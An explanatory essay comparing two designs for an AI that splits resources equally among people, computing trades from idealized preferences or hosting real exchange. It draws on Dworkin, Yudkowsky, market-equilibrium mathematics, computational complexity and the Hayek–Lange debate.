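# Computed trade or real exchange after an equal split of resources: two designs for an AI that serves everyone

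## The proposal and its two versions

Equal split with trade is a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. Every person receives a claim to an equal share of the resources the AI controls or can reach, and trade then improves on that starting point. The resources might be land, energy and computing power on Earth, and more expansive forms of the proposal include other stars and galaxies.

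The proposal has two versions. In computed trade, the AI works out once, at launch, which trades the owners would make if they were better informed and had thought for longer. It then puts the result into effect without anyone trading. In hosted exchange, the AI keeps a register of who owns what and enforces contracts, while people, or software agents acting for them, trade for as long as they like.

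Both versions begin from the same equal split and rely on trade, but they can lead to very different futures, as a small example shows.

### Why split equally and then trade

People disagree about what is good, and they disagree more as the stakes get larger. One person wants a quiet life near her grandchildren. Another thinks the best use of a galaxy is to fill it with as many happy minds as physics allows. If a designer writes values into an AI directly, somebody has to choose them, and everyone with different values has a reason to fight over the choice. An equal split requires people to agree only that nobody starts with a better claim than anybody else.

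An equal split on its own, though, wastes a lot of value. Suppose there are only two people, Ana and Ben, and two goods, the land on Earth and the distant galaxies. Ana values all of the land at 9 and all of the galaxies at 1, and Ben's values are the reverse. Assume that half of a good is worth half as much. With half of each good, each person has a bundle worth 5. If Ana gives Ben her half of the galaxies for his half of the land, each has a bundle worth 9. Economists call this improvement, measured by each person's own values, the gains from trade. The trade works because Ana and Ben value the goods differently, so Ana doesn't have to change Ben's mind about galaxies.

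This is the main attraction of the proposal, but it has limits. Trade reliably benefits participants only if they know what they are giving up, and it can harm third parties who had no say. An equal split also still requires moral decisions about who counts as a person, whether future people and animals get shares, and what owners may do within their own shares. If only people alive at launch receive claims, they become something like oligarchs over everyone born later. That is a serious objection to the proposal, but it applies to both versions, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

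The notion of idealized preferences separates the two versions. A person's idealized preferences are what she would want if she were better informed and had reflected for longer, under some stated procedure. The procedure has to specify which facts she learns, how long she reflects, whether she does so alone or with others, and which changes of mind count as insight rather than damage.

Suppose Ana has never given galaxies much thought, but after a few years of study she would come to see things as Ben does, with the land worth 1 and the galaxies worth 9. An AI that computes the trade from idealized preferences finds that both people want the same thing, so there's nothing to swap and each keeps half of everything. In a hosted exchange, Ana trades her share of the galaxies for Ben's share of the land on the first day. When she later changes her mind, she holds all of the land, which she now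 values at 1, while the half of everything she started with would be worth 5 to her.

Present-day Ana can complain about the computed result too. By her current values, the AI left her with 5 when a willing partner was ready to bring her to 9. A good part of the dispute between the two designs is about whether the AI should serve present-day Ana or the later Ana. Much of the rest is about whether anyone, including a very capable AI, can find out what the later Ana would want.

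### The designs as procedures

Computed trade, in its pure form, runs as follows:

1. The designers supply an inventory of the resources, a list of the people who count, and a procedure for idealizing preferences. The AI also needs a model of each person that is detailed enough to run the procedure on.
2. The AI works out each person's idealized preferences and assigns each person the same budget.
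3. It searches for an allocation that these idealized owners would reach by trading, for instance by finding prices at which everyone can afford the bundle they like best and nothing is left over.
4. It puts that allocation into effect.

The result is a complete assignment of resources. How much remains open afterwards depends on how the AI carries it out. The AI might give Ana title to her half of the galaxies and let her decide what to do there, or it might build what idealized Ana would have built, leaving her nothing to decide. Either way, the division itself is fixed. This kind of result is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs that is impossible or prohibitively hard for later people to change.

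Hosted exchange needs less to get going:

1. The designers supply the inventory, the list of people, and a set of rules for titles and contracts. The AI needs no model of anyone's preferences.
2. The AI records an equal claim for each person.
3. People make offers to one another. The AI registers transfers, holds the parties to their contracts and settles disputes.

Real exchange has no last step. Its output at any moment is the current register, and whatever people have not yet used up, sold or committed by contract remains open. On the first day that is nearly everything, but it may shrink quickly. If Ana sells her whole share in the first week and the buyer never wants to sell it back, her own choice will have left her position as fixed as it would be under a computed trade.

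### Four choices that come bundled

Each design combines several decisions that could be made separately. People tend to treat them as one decision when they compare "letting the AI work it out" with "letting people trade."

The traders are idealized people in computed trade and actual people in hosted exchange. But an actual person could instruct an AI agent to bargain for what she would want on reflection. This would bring idealized preferences into hosted exchange one owner at a time, with each owner's consent. An AI could also compute a trade from the preferences people have today, without idealizing them.

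The AI need not compute trades at launch. It could wait a century while people think, or it could recompute them every fifty years with updated preferences. Each recomputation could start from current holdings or from a new equal split. These are very different policies, because a new split takes back whatever people have built or saved in the meantime.

Either version can be more or less final, depending on its rules. Under computed trade, the AI could present its calculated allocation as a proposal that people accept or reject before it takes effect, a step known as ratification. A hosted exchange can be quite final if its rules allow perpetual contracts and its enforcement never fails. Courts today refuse to uphold some bargains, and bankruptcy wipes out others. A perfect enforcer with no such exceptions would make contracts far more binding than any people now sign.

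Both designs as described make the AI the enforcer, though a court or a treaty body could do this instead, with the AI as adviser. Ana has to trust the AI a great deal under either design, because an AI that can guarantee her title to a galaxy against everyone else can also take the galaxy away from her. This is true even of hosted exchange, where the AI may seem only to keep records.

Keeping these apart changes what each objection applies to. Someone who worries that the AI will guess wrongly about idealized preferences is objecting to who trades, and could still accept a trade computed from actual preferences. Someone who worries about permanence should want the trade to be ratified or recomputed, and should examine the contract rules of a hosted exchange just as closely.

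### Two ancestors

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described something close to hosted exchange in *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981). Shipwreck survivors wash up on a rich, uninhabited island with no prospect of rescue for years. They accept that nobody has a prior right to anything there and that they should divide the island's resources equally. Dworkin proposes the envy test to check whether they have done so. A division fails the test if, once it is complete, anyone would prefer somebody else's bundle to their own. Economists call a division that passes the test "envy-free".

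Identical bundles would pass the envy test automatically, but Dworkin didn't think that was good enough. Some things, such as a milking cow, can't be divided. And suppose the person in charge swapped everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then handed out equal baskets. Nobody would envy anybody, yet a survivor who hates both would have a fair complaint. So Dworkin gives each survivor the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake, and appoints an auctioneer. The auctioneer lists the island's goods and adjusts prices until every lot sells to exactly one buyer. Survivors can change their bids or ask for the lots to be cut up differently, and the process repeats until everyone is content. Then nobody envies anyone else's purchases, because anyone who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought it with the same number of shells.

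Actual people do the bidding here. But Dworkin saw that the result wouldn't last, since some survivors would soon fall ill and others would turn out to have talents that pay well. To deal with this kind of bad luck, he proposed an imaginary insurance market. One works out what cover people would have bought if they had all faced the same odds, then taxes and compensates them as if they had bought it. The essay on which hosted exchange is modeled therefore also contains a small computed trade, which is some evidence that the two designs are less like rival philosophies than they first appear.

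Computed trade has a more direct ancestor in the AI literature. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish for with more knowledge, quicker thinking and a character closer to the one people hope to have. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's term, is for B, and someone who simply hands over A has not really helped him. The AI's task is to carry out this sort of extrapolation for everyone, on questions far harder than boxes. (Yudkowsky regarded the details as provisional, and added a note that the document had gone out of date in two days.)

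This scheme has no shares or owners. The AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes cohere, which depends on how many people hold a wish and on how strong and clear it is. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Computed trade also extrapolates people's wishes, but doesn't need them to cohere. Ana and Ben can keep disagreeing, as long as each gets a bundle they like.

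It may also drop some of the caution. Yudkowsky describes three things that make an extrapolation less reliable. Spread is unpredictability in what the extrapolated person would want, muddle is self-contradiction in her wishes, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. All three should limit what the AI may bring about much more than what it may prevent. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI sets the problem aside and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. A computed trade that assigns every resource on the first day doesn't allow this kind of waiting unless its designers hold some resources in reserve.

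The same document contains arguments for both actual and idealized people. Yudkowsky thinks that among humans, Fred's "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. But he also imagines a genie that warns Fred about a dangerous wish and then grants it when Fred angrily insists. He sees little moral difference between granting that wish and shooting Fred. An AI that warns Ana about a ruinous sale and then registers it looks a lot like the genie. Defenders of hosted exchange need either a reason to think the AI is closer to a friend who accepts Fred's answer, or rules about which sales it will register.

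### The AI 2040 thread

No published work seems to compare the two designs directly. The closest is a comment thread from July 2026. A comparison therefore has to draw on the economics of markets and contracts, the philosophy of equality, the debate over idealized preferences, and recent writing on how to divide resources after advanced AI.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, prompted the discussion. It recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, and its epilogue gives everyone tradable shares in space. One commenter beneath the announcement was unhappy that large parts of the universe might go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. A defender of the plan pointed to its bans on slavery and torture, said the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas over the future, and asked what else the critics had in mind. The commenter answered with coherent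 extrapolated volition, or some other process of idealization, and was "confused and dismayed" at how rarely it now came up.

The reply conceded most of the point. Its writer was planning a post on the same complaint, but had left extrapolation out because the plan was supposed to fit in a paragraph that a fairly smart person could read and accept as fair, and no such paragraph existed for extrapolation. One commenter offered a one-sentence version, in which people would be warned whenever they would certainly later wish they had been. Another commenter objected that extrapolation goes well beyond warnings, because it means optimizing the world according to what people would later wish.

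One participant then suggested that the AI ask what a person's later self, after a thousand years of thought, would do if it were trying to help the present one, and act only where the answers agree across time and across many simulated runs. This responds to a common objection, that the later self might be so alien that the present person has no reason to adopt its wishes. The revision would soften the conflict between the two Anas, but it makes the procedure even harder to explain in a paragraph.

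The paragraph test matters for getting people to agree to a plan, but it is weak evidence of which plan would turn out better once adopted. Hosted exchange has an initial advantage with the public because titles and contracts are familiar. Computed trade can also be described briefly ("the AI works out the deals you would make if you had time to think"), but most of what people ought to worry about is in the clause "if you had time to think."

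The plan's proponents were not firmly committed to trade among actual people either. A commenter asked why the delegates in the story don't have their AIs solve moral philosophy first and negotiate the treaty on space afterwards. Someone replying for the AI Futures Project agreed that this is basically the right move if the AIs are philosophically competent enough, and explained that the epilogue described a specific settlement to be concrete. They also admitted that such competence might be very hard to produce and might not come by default. A later commenter also preferred a handoff to a well-aligned AI, but granted that it would be harder to sell politically.

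Wei Dai raised the worry that bears most directly on hosted exchange, asking what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to a creed permanently, partly to show their loyalty to one another. A defender of the plan expected this to be rare, since it would take an odd mix of strategic foresight about AI and religious orthodoxy. The reply was that it takes no strategy, because among billions of believers somebody will try it as soon as it works, and others will copy them. If that's right, people can lock in their values without any central calculation, by using their own shares and their own AIs as they please. The defender tentatively proposed a global rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up.

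## How an AI would compute the trade

To compute a trade, an AI needs a definite way to determine what the owners would end up with. The standard candidate in economics is competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, which consists of a price for each good and an allocation. Everyone has the same budget and gets the bundle she likes best among those she can afford, and at those prices total demand for each good equals its supply. Dworkin's clamshell auction is meant to find such prices with real bidders. An AI with a model of each bidder could calculate those prices without an auction.

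### From an inventory to an allocation

The AI first lists the goods. A good that is missing from the list has no price, and if the list groups unlike things together, the AI will miss possible trades. For example, if all "distant resources" count as one good, someone who cares only about the Andromeda galaxy can't concentrate her share there. A finer list fixes this but makes the calculation longer.

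Next, the AI gives each person a budget of 1 in a currency that has no use outside the calculation. It also needs a utility function for each person, which is a formula that gives a higher number to bundles that person likes better. Getting these formulas right is a large, separate problem, and this section assumes it has been solved.

The AI then looks for prices at which demand equals supply. It can start with any prices, work out what everyone would buy, raise the price of any good that people want more of than there is, lower the price of any good with some left over, and repeat until neither kind remains. It assigns each person what she would buy at the final prices.

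In the earlier example, every acre was worth as much to Ana as the last, so she and Ben swapped everything. Suppose instead that both want some of each good. There is one unit of near resources and one unit of distant resources, and n and d are the amounts a person holds. Ana's utility is n^0.8 d^0.2 and Ben's is n^0.3 d^0.7. With utility functions of this form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, a person always spends a fixed fraction of her budget on each good, equal to that good's exponent.

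Ana spends 0.8 on near resources and Ben spends 0.3, for a total of 1.1. There is one unit to buy, so its price must be 1.1. Likewise, the price of distant resources is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. Ana's 0.8 buys her 0.8/1.1 = 0.727 of the near resources, and her remaining 0.2 buys 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 of the distant ones. Ben gets the rest.

| | Near | Distant | Utility of equal split | Utility after trade | Utility of the other's bundle |
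|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.727 | 0.222 | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.336 |
| Ben | 0.273 | 0.778 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.317 |

Half of each good costs 0.55 + 0.45 = 1 at these prices, which is one budget, so starting with equal budgets is equivalent to starting with half of each good. In effect, Ana has given Ben 0.278 of the distant resources for 0.227 of the near ones, and both amounts are worth 0.25. With these formulas, doubling a bundle doubles its utility, so Ana is as well off as if she held 57.4% of each good.

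### Why the result is envy-free and efficient

As in Dworkin's auction, the result is envy-free because Ana and Ben could each have afforded the other's bundle. The last column of the table confirms that neither comes close to wanting to switch. In *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007), the economist William Thomson credits Duncan Foley with bringing the no-envy test into economics in 1967, though Jan Tinbergen had discussed it in 1953.

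The result is also Pareto efficient, which means that no other allocation would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose such an allocation existed. Whoever gained would hold a bundle costing more than 1, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else would hold a bundle costing at least 1, since anyone just as happy with a cheaper bundle could have spent the difference on something she wanted. Ana's and Ben's bundles would therefore cost more than 2 in total. But all the goods together cost exactly 2, so no such allocation exists.

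Other divisions are also efficient and envy-free. Ben could get practically all of the gain, with utilities of 0.500 for Ana and 0.638 for Ben, or Ana could, with 0.640 for Ana and 0.500 for Ben. Thomson introduces the equal-budget equilibrium as a convenient way to reach an envy-free and efficient allocation, and at that point claims no other merit for it.

He notes that it does have a practical merit: it requires the least communication of any procedure that reaches envy-free and efficient allocations. People need to know only the prices and their own wishes. This matters less to an AI that already has a full model of everyone, but it would matter a great deal to people trading for themselves.

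The common prices matter more once there are three or more people. Suppose Carol has the same tastes as Ana, but Ana finds Ben first and makes a good trade. Carol might still hold her original equal share, so trade hasn't harmed her, but she envies Ana. If people judge their trades correctly, trading in pairs from an equal split leaves everyone at least as well off as they began, but some may still prefer what someone else ends up with.

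### The Eisenberg-Gale program

For utilities like Ana's and Ben's, the AI doesn't have to hunt for prices. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found in 1959 that it can solve a single maximization problem. Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria (2021), in *Matching Markets*, write it out for any number of people, with each person's logarithm weighted by her budget. With two people and equal budgets, it is:

maximize ln(Ana's utility) + ln(Ben's utility)

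subject to handing out no more than one unit of each good.

Suppose Ana has a share n of the near resources. Giving her slightly more raises the sum at a rate of 0.8/n, and taking it from Ben lowers the sum at a rate of 0.3/(1 − n). At the maximum these rates are equal, which gives n = 0.727. Both rates are then 1.1, which is the price of near resources. The same calculation for Ana's share d of the distant resources sets 0.2/d equal to 0.7/(1 − d), which gives d = 0.222 and a price of 0.9. Each price is the rate at which an extra unit of the good would raise the maximum, so the AI gets the prices as a by-product of solving the problem.

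Eisenberg later found a general condition under which this shortcut is valid. *Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands* (2019) recounts that the program's solutions and market equilibria correspond one to one if utilities are homogeneous of degree one, meaning that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. Ana's and Ben's formulas meet this condition because their exponents add up to 1.

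This condition is easy to violate by accident. Squaring Ben's formula doesn't change his preferences, since whichever of two bundles scored higher still does. But it doubles his logarithm, so the program treats him as if he had twice Ana's budget, and Ana's share of the near resources falls from 0.727 to 0.571. An AI that took its utility numbers from a model of each person, without converting them to meet this condition, could give some people more than others without anyone noticing.

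The Eisenberg-Gale program maximizes a sum of logarithms of utilities, which is the same as maximizing the product of the utilities. John Nash's bargaining rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get if the talks failed, so the program fits Nash's rule if failure leaves both with nothing. But if Ana and Ben failed to agree, each would still own half of everything, worth 0.5. With that baseline, Nash's rule gives Ana about 0.571 and Ben about 0.570. The two bargains differ very little in this example, but a designer who wants the AI to compute "the bargain people would reach" still has to say which one is meant.

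*Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) notes that, for goods that everyone likes and utilities of this general kind, the equal-budget equilibrium is easy to compute and determines a unique level of utility for each person. ("Manna" is the fair-division literature's word for whatever there is to divide.) If real preferences were like this, the mathematics would be easy for the AI.

### When there are several equilibria

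Homogeneous utilities imply that a person who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. Real people don't buy this way. For example, someone may want a secure home for her grandchildren before she takes any interest in galaxies. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) points out that with preferences like these, the link between the equilibrium and the product of utilities no longer holds in general. There may also be more than one equilibrium.

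Suppose near resources are worth 9 per unit to Ana until she has three quarters of them, after which she has no use for more. Distant resources are always worth 1 per unit to her. Ben is her mirror image, with distant resources worth 9 per unit up to three quarters and near resources always worth 1. An equal split is worth 5 to each of them. Three different sets of prices make demand equal supply:

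| Price of near | Price of distant | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 5.00 | 7.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 7.22 | 5.00 |

In the second row, distant resources are so cheap that Ben gets his three quarters for 0.15. He spends the other 0.85 on near resources, which he wants only mildly, and this helps keep them expensive. Ana ends up with 0.528 of the near resources and 0.25 of the distant ones, which leaves her no better off than if she had never traded. She doesn't envy Ben, though, because his bundle, like hers, is worth exactly 5 to her. All three outcomes are efficient and envy-free.

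The AI has to choose one equilibrium. It could choose the one with the largest product of utilities, which here is the even equilibrium (49, against about 36 for the others). That seems reasonable, but it's a further moral decision by the designers, and Ben would have grounds to object. If the designers don't decide, the choice depends on arbitrary details of the software, such as the prices at which the search begins.

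A hosted exchange could also settle at any of these outcomes, depending on opening offers and early deals, so both designs share the problem of having several possible results. But the AI would need to justify selecting one result and making it permanent, while a result reached by chance through trading might not need the same justification.

Larger economies do not, in general, guarantee a single competitive outcome. Economists showed in the 1970s that the combined demand of many people can respond to prices in almost any way, even when each person's choices are consistent. Burdens, such as a contaminated site that somebody has to look after, make the problem worse. In *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) found that when each person's utility is a simple sum over items, there is a single competitive outcome for dividing goods but possibly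 exponentially many for dividing bads. With a mixture, the outcome is again unique if some division leaves everybody with positive utility. An inventory that includes galaxies would presumably meet that condition, at least where a simple sum describes people's preferences fairly well.

### How hard it is to find one

Even when an equilibrium exists, the AI may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. In a class of search problems called PPAD, a solution always exists, but the known general methods may need exponentially many steps to reach it. A PPAD problem is PPAD-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. One example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nobody has found a fast general method for PPAD-complete problems.

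Chen, Dai and colleagues (2009) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* that finding market prices is also PPAD-complete, even in markets that look simple. In these markets, a person's utility is the sum of the values they get from each good, and each value rises along a line with at most one bend. Ana's value for near resources has this shape, since they are worth 9 per unit to her up to a limit and further units are worth nothing. The result holds even if everyone starts with only a few goods and wants only a few.

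The proof encodes a chosen two-player game in a market. It starts with a market in which every equilibrium price lies between 1 and 2, so each price minus 1 is a number between 0 and 1. It then adds traders with small holdings, whose purchases force those numbers to encode an equilibrium of the game. Anyone who can find the prices can therefore solve the game.

Traders in these markets start with different goods, whereas computed trade starts with budgets. *Spending is not Easier than Trading* (2009) extends the hardness result to markets with fixed budgets. Approximate answers are also hard to compute. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues proved in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (2026) that with fixed budgets, finding any approximation better than 1/11 is PPAD-complete. Equal budgets are a special case of fixed ones, and a special case can be easier than the general problem,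 but there's no obvious reason to expect that here.

These worst-case results concern markets that mathematicians built to be difficult, and nobody knows whether actual people's idealized preferences would produce markets like them. Many cases are easy to compute. Chen and colleagues list fast methods for linear and Cobb-Douglas utilities, and cite a price-adjustment procedure that quickly gets close to equilibrium when goods are substitutes, meaning that raising one good's price never reduces demand for the others.

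"Fast" here is a technical term for how running time grows with the size of the problem. For linear utilities with fixed budgets, Xu and colleagues cite an algorithm whose running time grows with (n + m)^4 log(n + m), for n people and m goods. With eight billion people, that expression is about 10^41. This is an upper bound on growth, not an estimate of how long a good method would take in practice, but it shows that an AI able to solve the two-person problem instantly might still need substantial computation to solve it for everyone.

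A real market has the same difficulty finding an equilibrium. If billions of people trading with each other reliably reached one in a short time, an AI could find it in a comparable time by simulating them. So computational hardness is a poor argument for hosted exchange over computed trade. It does affect what each design can promise. Whoever runs a hosted exchange doesn't have to claim that it is in equilibrium, and people can keep trading if it isn't. But the argument that a computed trade is envy-free requires an exact equilibrium. With approximate prices, people may ask for more of some good than there is, and the AI then has to give somebody less than she would have chosen.

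### Goods that cannot be divided

So far, Ana and Ben could split every good as finely as they liked. Now suppose the only thing either of them wants is a single holy site, which only one person can own. Both ask for it at any price up to 1, and neither can afford it at any higher price. No price makes demand equal supply, so there is no equilibrium.

Adding something divisible can solve the problem. Suppose the galaxies are also for sale, and both people would give up three sevenths of them for the site. If the site costs 0.6 and all the galaxies together cost 1.4, one person buys the site and 0.286 of the galaxies, the other buys 0.714 of the galaxies, and neither envies the other. This fails only if both people value the site above all the galaxies put together, as some religious people may well do, because then even all the galaxies wouldn't make up for not getting the site.

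When an exact solution doesn't exist, the AI has to approximate. In 2011 the economist Eric Budish proposed making budgets slightly unequal and allowing small mismatches between supply and demand. If Ana's budget were 1.01 and Ben's 1.00, a price of 1.005 would give her the holy site. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2013) reports that business schools use this method to assign students to classes. It also proves that finding the approximate solution Budish showed to exist is PPAD-complete, and that finding one with tighter guarantees is NP-complete, which is harder still.

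A student who narrowly misses a popular class loses something, but she can take other classes or wait for another term. A believer who loses the only holy site because her budget was one per cent smaller has lost something close to a lottery, and it would be little comfort to her that the result was "approximately fair". The AI could instead hold an open lottery, divide the site by time, or leave it out of the sale.

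Preferences can cause similar trouble even when every good is divisible. Someone may want a whole galaxy for a project and have no use for half of one. Such preferences are non-convex, which roughly means the person would rather have either of two extremes than a mixture of them. Thomson cites Varian's *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974) for the finding that there may then be no allocation that is both envy-free and efficient. A large population helps. The game theorist Robert Aumann states in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964) that an equilibrium can exist without convexity if there are so many traders that no individual makes a difference.

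### Whether bargainers would reach these prices

Even if the AI has found exact prices and only one set exists, idealized versions of Ana and Ben, left to bargain, might not have traded at 1.1 and 0.9. Each is half of the market and has no reason to treat prices as fixed, so they might settle anywhere between Ben taking all the gains and Ana taking all of them. Aumann holds that competitive equilibrium makes economic sense only under perfect competition, where no trader is large enough to move prices.

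The mathematics of bargaining therefore starts with a different idea, the core. An allocation is in the core if no group of people could withdraw with the resources they started with, trade among themselves, and all do better. For Ana and Ben alone, the core is every efficient deal that leaves each of them with at least 0.5. Every competitive equilibrium is in the core, but a small market usually has many other core outcomes.

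Competition rules out the other deals. Suppose there are two Anas and two Bens, each starting with half a unit of each good, and both Bens insist on the deal that gives them nearly all the gain from trade. Each Ana would get 0.656 near and 0.169 distant, worth 0.500 to her, and each Ben would get a bundle worth 0.638 to him. But the two Anas can deal with only one Ben. One Ana makes the same trade with him, so he still gets 0.638, and the Anas then pool their goods and split them evenly. Each Ana now holds 0.578 near and 0.335 distant, worth 0.518. They can give this Ben a little of their gain so that he also prefers the arrangement, while the excluded Ben is left with his equal share. The original deal therefore fails, because the excluded Ben would have offered better terms to avoid being left out.

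More copies of each person mean more ways to undercut a lopsided deal. Francis Edgeworth saw the pattern in 1881, and Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf gave a general proof in 1963. Border (2006) sets out a version in *Core of a replica economy*, assuming that people always want more of every good, that small changes in a bundle don't cause jumps in preference, and that people strictly prefer mixtures to extremes. If an allocation stays in the core however many times one copies the whole population, some prices support it as a competitive equilibrium (with a technical qualification about the budgets). This gives computed trade some support, because with enough bargainers of each kind, only deals at or near market prices would last.

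The theorem, though, requires the number of traders of each type to be very large compared with the number of types, which Aumann thought far from economic reality. His own version allows every trader to be different, but it needs an infinite population in which nobody is individually significant. An equal split helps meet that condition, since nobody begins with more than anyone else, but it helps less if people bargain in blocs. A church whose billion members instruct one agent would be more like General Motors, Aumann's example of a trader too large for his model.

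The core assumes that any group of bargainers can find each other, compare offers and agree on a joint plan without effort or expense. Real people can't do this, but idealized, simulated ones perhaps could. The theorem describes which deals would survive, but not how the bargainers would reach one or how to choose among several equilibria. All three outcomes in the earlier table, including the one in which Ana gains nothing, stay in the core however many Anas and Bens there are.

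For widely shared tastes, the AI can reasonably present its prices as a prediction of where hard bargaining would end. But when a taste is rare, such as when only two people in the world care about a particular moon, there are no other competitors to limit what either can demand, so any price the AI sets between them comes from a rule its designers chose.

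## What the AI would need to know about idealized preferences

The trade between Ana and Ben depended on two numbers, the 0.8 in her formula and the 0.3 in his, which describe how much each cares about near resources. A real computed trade would need a similar description of every person, covering far more than two goods. The AI would have to know how Ana ranks bundles she has never seen, some containing things nobody has owned. It would also have to know how she would rank them after years of reflection that she hasn't done.

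The AI may not need to know Ana's preferences exactly. Suppose a million people have Ana's tastes and a million have Ben's, so that the prices stay at 1.1 and 0.9 whatever the AI believes about Ana alone. If the AI puts her number at 0.6, it buys her too much of the distant resources, and her utility is 0.524 instead of 0.574, which is still better than the 0.500 she would get by keeping her equal share. Trading leaves her better off than keeping that share if the AI's estimate is between 0.55 and about 0.95, and worse off if the estimate is outside that range. If the AI mistakes her tastes for Ben's, her utility falls to 0.336.

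Suppose the AI knows the population's average tastes perfectly but nothing about individuals. The average of 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.55, so the AI still gets both prices right. But because it doesn't know how people differ, it buys everyone the same bundle, an equal share of each good, and nobody gains anything from trade.

### Collecting information and combining it

Economists argued about a similar problem for much of the twentieth century, in the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a complex economy couldn't manage without market prices. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, much as the AI does when it adjusts prices step by step. By 1967 he thought trial and error was unnecessary because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he saw the market as an old, slow way of computing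 the same solution.

Computed trade is Lange's idea with a far better computer. The best-known objection to it, from Hayek (1945), *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, concerns knowledge rather than computing speed. Hayek grants that if someone knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, finding the best use of those means would be a matter of logic. But nobody knows all this, because the knowledge is scattered among people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. A shipper, for example, makes his living by knowing which steamers have spare room, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that soon pass. A central office that works from statistics has to group together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may matter in a particular case. Prices let people adjust to one another without sharing everything they know. If tin becomes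 scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

*Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy for the far future, distinguishes between aggregating information, which means combining what people have already revealed, and eliciting it, which means getting people to reveal it. Markets do both, but Lange's computer only aggregates. Goldstein and Salib accept that better machines can take over aggregation, but they don't see how a machine would replace markets in eliciting information. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can't readily put it into words. Ana can't write down her formula, but when she chooses between two houses at two prices, her choice reveals something about it.

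An AI might learn people's tacit knowledge without asking them. Yudkowsky allows for an extrapolation that starts from a complete readout of a person's brain, and a good enough readout would include what the person can't articulate. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of his 1968 lecture, Hayek concedes that a society could produce more than any market does if someone could gather all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire and enter it into a computer. He thought it unfair to judge markets by a standard that no known method could reach. A superintelligent AI with brain scans might reach it, so this part of the case for markets depends on technology.

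Goldstein and Salib also take from that lecture the stronger view that the information may not exist until somebody faces prices and chooses. In that case Ana forms her ranking of galaxies, at least in part, when she has to decide, so the AI could not read a complete ranking in her head beforehand. The AI could simulate Ana choosing from a price list, but it might have to simulate much more, because her taste for distant places may depend on having lived in one, among neighbours who are making choices of their own. Lange observed that people began to want television sets only after there was a television industry. He meant this as an argument for planning investment centrally, but it also suggests that a complete list of wants would be hard to draw up on the first day.

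Some of Hayek's argument loses its force here. His examples are mostly about production, and an AI that ran the mines and the ships would probably know more about idle capacity than any shipper. But the other knowledge he mentions, about "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", would stay private.

### How much people would have to say

If the AI can't read people's preferences, it has to ask. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, worked out how long the answers would be. They consider people dividing up items that can't be split, where an item's value may depend on what else a person gets. A holy site, for example, may be worth more together with the road that leads to it. With 30 items there are more than a billion possible bundles, so nobody can say what each one is worth to her. A well-designed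 conversation might avoid this problem by asking only about bundles that could be in the best allocation.

Nisan and Segal proved a limit on how much this can help. Even if everyone is honest, any conversation that is sure to find the allocation with the greatest total value must also reveal prices at which each person would choose what the allocation gives her.

To see why, suppose Ana and Ben finish such a conversation and settle on an allocation. Either of them might have said exactly the same things with somewhat different preferences. Since each spoke only from their own preferences, any possible Ana and any possible Ben would have reached the same allocation together, and it has to be best for every such pair. Now take an alternative that Ana might prefer. The most that any possible Ana would gain from the move can't exceed the least that any possible Ben would lose, because otherwise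 the move would raise the total for some pair. An amount of money between those two figures works as a price for the move, since no possible Ana has a reason to pay it and no possible Ben has a reason to accept it. Anyone who followed the conversation could therefore work out a price for every alternative.

In the hard cases, each bundle has its own price. With two people and 40 items, guaranteeing any improvement over giving everything to whoever values it most takes at least 16 gigabytes of messages, which Nisan and Segal put at 164 years of continuous typing. Their theorem measures value in money, which a computed trade doesn't use. But in separate work Segal proved a similar result for a large class of other rules for choosing an outcome. Under those rules, the messages have to identify, for each person, a set of options in which the proposed outcome is best for her.

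Many cases are much easier. If goods are divisible and people like mixtures, as Ana and Ben do, one price per good is enough. The same is true if people treat the items as substitutes, although Nisan and Segal call this condition very restrictive. When all the items are alike, people can get very close to the best allocation with short messages.

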